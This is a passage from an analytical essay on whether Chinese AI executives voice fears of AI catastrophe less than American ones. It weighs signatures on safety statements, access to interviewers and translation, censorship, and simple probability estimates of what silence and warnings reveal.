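There is also no single Chinese view for the executives to share. Logogram points out that Chinese researchers know the Western arguments well and disagree among themselves about the danger, as Western researchers do. Huang Tiejun has long expected AGI only around 2045, but he still signed the pause letter. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, thought in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines that still had only rudimentary intelligence.

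### Who gets the question

Some of the difference comes from how the evidence reaches us. American leaders have mostly given probabilities because an interviewer asked, and nobody is known to have invited a Chinese executive to sign the 2023 statement. English-speaking readers hear of a remark made in Chinese only if somebody finds and translates it, and the translation can change its force, as it did with Xu's.

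The few cases in which leaders from both countries had the same opportunity don't show the usual pattern. Anyone could sign the Superintelligence Statement online, but among leaders of the eight companies in the AI Safety Index, the only signatory was Chinese. When a reporter asked Xu in September about American calls to slow down, he conceded more than Mark Zuckerberg or Jensen Huang did. These are only two cases, and both are weak evidence: the Future of Life Institute may have identified the wrong Peng Zhang as the signatory, and Xu's company mainly sells equipment.

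However, Altman wrote his blog post and Amodei his essays without being asked. Chinese executives also choose what to say in their own speeches and letters. Wu spoke at Alibaba's own conference and Tang Jie wrote a letter to his staff, but apparently neither said that the technology might end humanity. Better searching and translation would probably turn up more Chinese warnings, but not a Chinese equivalent of *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

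### What the exceptions favour

Zhang Peng, Tang Jie and StepFun's Zhu Yibo are the serving heads of Chinese companies who have signed warnings. All three lead young companies that train large models, and none is from a giant such as Alibaba or Tencent. This pattern supports the idea that the type of company matters.

Z.ai also grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, where Tang is a professor. Singer and colleagues describe Tsinghua as the centre of China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, and say that many of the experts who have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk are based there. Zhang and Tang may have signed the IDAIS statements as much as members of that academic circle as heads of a business, which fits the division of roles. They signed when scientists invited them, so access also matters.

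The capability gap doesn't easily explain why the same three men signed, because none of them led a company at the frontier at the time. Their signatures show that the subject isn't completely banned, but leaders may still be cautious about discussing it, since all three only signed joint statements.

Zuckerberg and Huang are exceptions among American leaders in not sounding alarmed. Censorship, chip shortages and limited press access cannot explain this, because both men can speak freely, journalists question them constantly, and Meta and Nvidia do not lack computing power. That leaves commercial interest and honest disagreement, which could also keep a Chinese chief executive from sounding alarmed.

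Any of these explanations could account for what people say in public but misdescribe what they think. Logogram notes that shrewd people in China generally don't voice beliefs that conflict with the Party's guidelines, though experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. The formula for an empty search shows how much this could matter. Let *d* now be the chance that a worried executive says so in public, and suppose that half the lab leaders in each country privately fear extinction. If six in ten of the worried Americans speak out, the chance that a silent American is worried falls from 50% to about 29%. If only one in twenty of the worried Chinese speaks out, the chance that a silent Chinese executive is worried falls only to about 49%, so his silence is very weak evidence that he isn't worried.

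Warnings are also weaker evidence of worry than they look, because an executive who isn't worried may still warn to attract recruits or customers, or to win favourable rules. As an invented example, suppose half of the American executives are worried, and that six in ten of the worried ones and two in ten of the others issue warnings. A warning then raises the chance that the speaker is worried from 50% to 75%.

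Companies' actions are a useful check on both records. According to Lee, DeepSeek tests its models for the most serious risks without publishing the results, so someone there thinks those risks are worth some staff time, even if Liang never mentions them. xAI failed the AI Safety Index despite Musk's many warnings.
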